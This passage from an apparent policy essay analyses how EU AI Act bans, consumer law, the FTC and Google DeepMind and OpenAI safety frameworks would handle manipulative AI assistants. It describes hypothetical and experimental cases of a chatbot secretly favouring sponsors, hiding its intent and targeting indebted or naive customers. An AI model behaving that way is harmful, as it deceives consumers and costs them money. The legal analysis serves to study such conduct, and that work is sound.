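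| Objective or effect | Either is enough | Either is enough |
| Material distortion | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts behaviour, with no separate test of informed decision-making |
| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely harm to that person, another person or a group | Actual or reasonably likely harm to that person or another person |

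A shopping assistant might secretly favour a sponsor's products, as in the book experiment. Its warm praise for a product would probably not count by itself as a prohibited technique under point (a). The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave lawful persuasion outside the ban, describing it as open and respectful of people's autonomy. But posing as a neutral adviser while hiding the sponsor looks much more like deception.

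The objective is easy to prove if the company instructed the assistant to promote the sponsor. If the assistant learned to do so from a training reward, an investigator could rely on the effect instead. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to decide whether the assistant had a goal of its own.

Material distortion is harder to show for one customer, who might have bought the product anyway, but an experiment can show it for a group. When the chatbot hid its intent, 40.7% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when it described all books neutrally. So about a third of the readers who chose a sponsored book in the first case would probably have chosen differently in the second, though nobody can tell which ones. Investigators would still have to show that the chatbot had impaired the readers' ability to make an informed decision.

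The case would most likely fail on significant harm. The guidelines accept that harm can be financial, but the price of a disappointing novel is hardly significant. An assistant that steered someone into an unaffordable loan could meet the test. An assistant that costs a million customers €5 each falls between these two cases. Point (a) mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that the losses should be added together, but it isn't clear that a court would agree.

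Point (b) doesn't require deception, so it could apply if the assistant picked out people in severe debt and offered them expensive credit, even if it named the lender. But it protects only people whose vulnerability comes from their age, disability or circumstances. Present bias is not listed, so point (b) wouldn't protect the slightly naive borrower in Heidhues and Koszegi's model unless she was also vulnerable for one of those reasons. An AI system that found naive customers through their past behaviour could therefore exploit many people whom point (b) doesn't cover.

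By the end of 2025, no authority appeared to have fined a company under either ban, so how courts will interpret these elements is largely guesswork.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Ordinary consumer law may protect shoppers better, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading practices that lead the average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. It also bans search results that hide paid placement, and a regulator could argue that a chatbot's recommendations count as search results.

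On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the proposal lists 52 practices that would always be unfair. It would expressly prohibit dark patterns, including false claims that a product is running out. The proposal does not protect anyone yet, because the European Parliament and the member states must still agree on it, and there is no timetable.

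Some of the proposed rules deal with default options. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the act would ban pre-ticked boxes, a sensible target because defaults strongly affect choices. The act would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Critics in the European Parliament object that this puts the burden on users, and the social democrats want such features off unless users turn them on. The Chilean test of cookie screens supports the critics' view, though people may care more about scrolling than about cookies.

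The act would also require a clear reminder before a free trial becomes a paid subscription. This could help subscribers who have forgotten the renewal date, but not those who know it and keep putting off cancelling. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) adds that subscriptions would have to be easier to cancel and that customers would have a right to reach a human in customer service. Subscribers who wanted to cancel would then not have to argue with a chatbot.

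The proposal also covers AI agents that conclude contracts. Jones Day explains that a business would have to ask people, when they first use such an agent, whether they want to confirm every contract, none or only certain types. For example, they could set a maximum price. A price limit prevents an expensive mistake, but the agent could still buy a sponsor's product below that limit.

Targeting would also face new limits. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, especially those linked to age or other characteristics. How much these safeguards would add to Article 5(1)(b) depends on whether "other characteristics" come to include a tendency to forget renewals or overestimate one's self-control.

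In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and an assistant that hid its sponsor could easily meet this test. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so a practice that cost a million people €5 each would be easier to challenge than under the AI Act.

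In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The case concerned web pages, which investigators could save and show to a court. If a chatbot worded its pitch differently for every customer, a regulator would need its conversation logs.

### What developers promise to check

AI companies also publish rules about which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm.

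If a model reached the threshold, the company would need to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, before releasing it widely. The company would also be expected to protect the model against theft, though Google DeepMind doesn't recommend the most costly security, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. The framework also sets a lower threshold, for significant but not severe harm, for biological and similar weapons but not for manipulation.

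*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, praises the lower thresholds but criticises the limited outside oversight. The framework doesn't specify when outside experts would take part or what they would see. Google DeepMind therefore largely decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as a risk to track, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. It handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and by investigating misuse and limiting the use of its products for political campaigning.

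In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and finds it unconvincing. OpenAI has a point that no single developer can prevent influence campaigns, but a developer can still measure how persuasive its own model is. Without that measurement, others will find it harder to prepare.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, does list harmful manipulation as a serious risk. It sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. Monitoring is better suited to influence campaigns, which can leave traces across many accounts, than to shopping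 assistants. A manipulative recommendation from a shopping assistant looks much like an honest one, and the harm appears only when someone compares customers' choices with what they would have chosen otherwise.

OpenAI's rules are still changing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began revising the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 for reasons related to cyberattacks. In October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

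Both companies' rules mainly address harm much greater than a bad purchase. OpenAI's governance framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples of severe harm, and its description of manipulation focuses on elections and public opinion. A chatbot that persuaded people to take slightly worse savings plans would probably not meet either company's threshold, even if it did so every day, so those customers would have to rely on consumer law.
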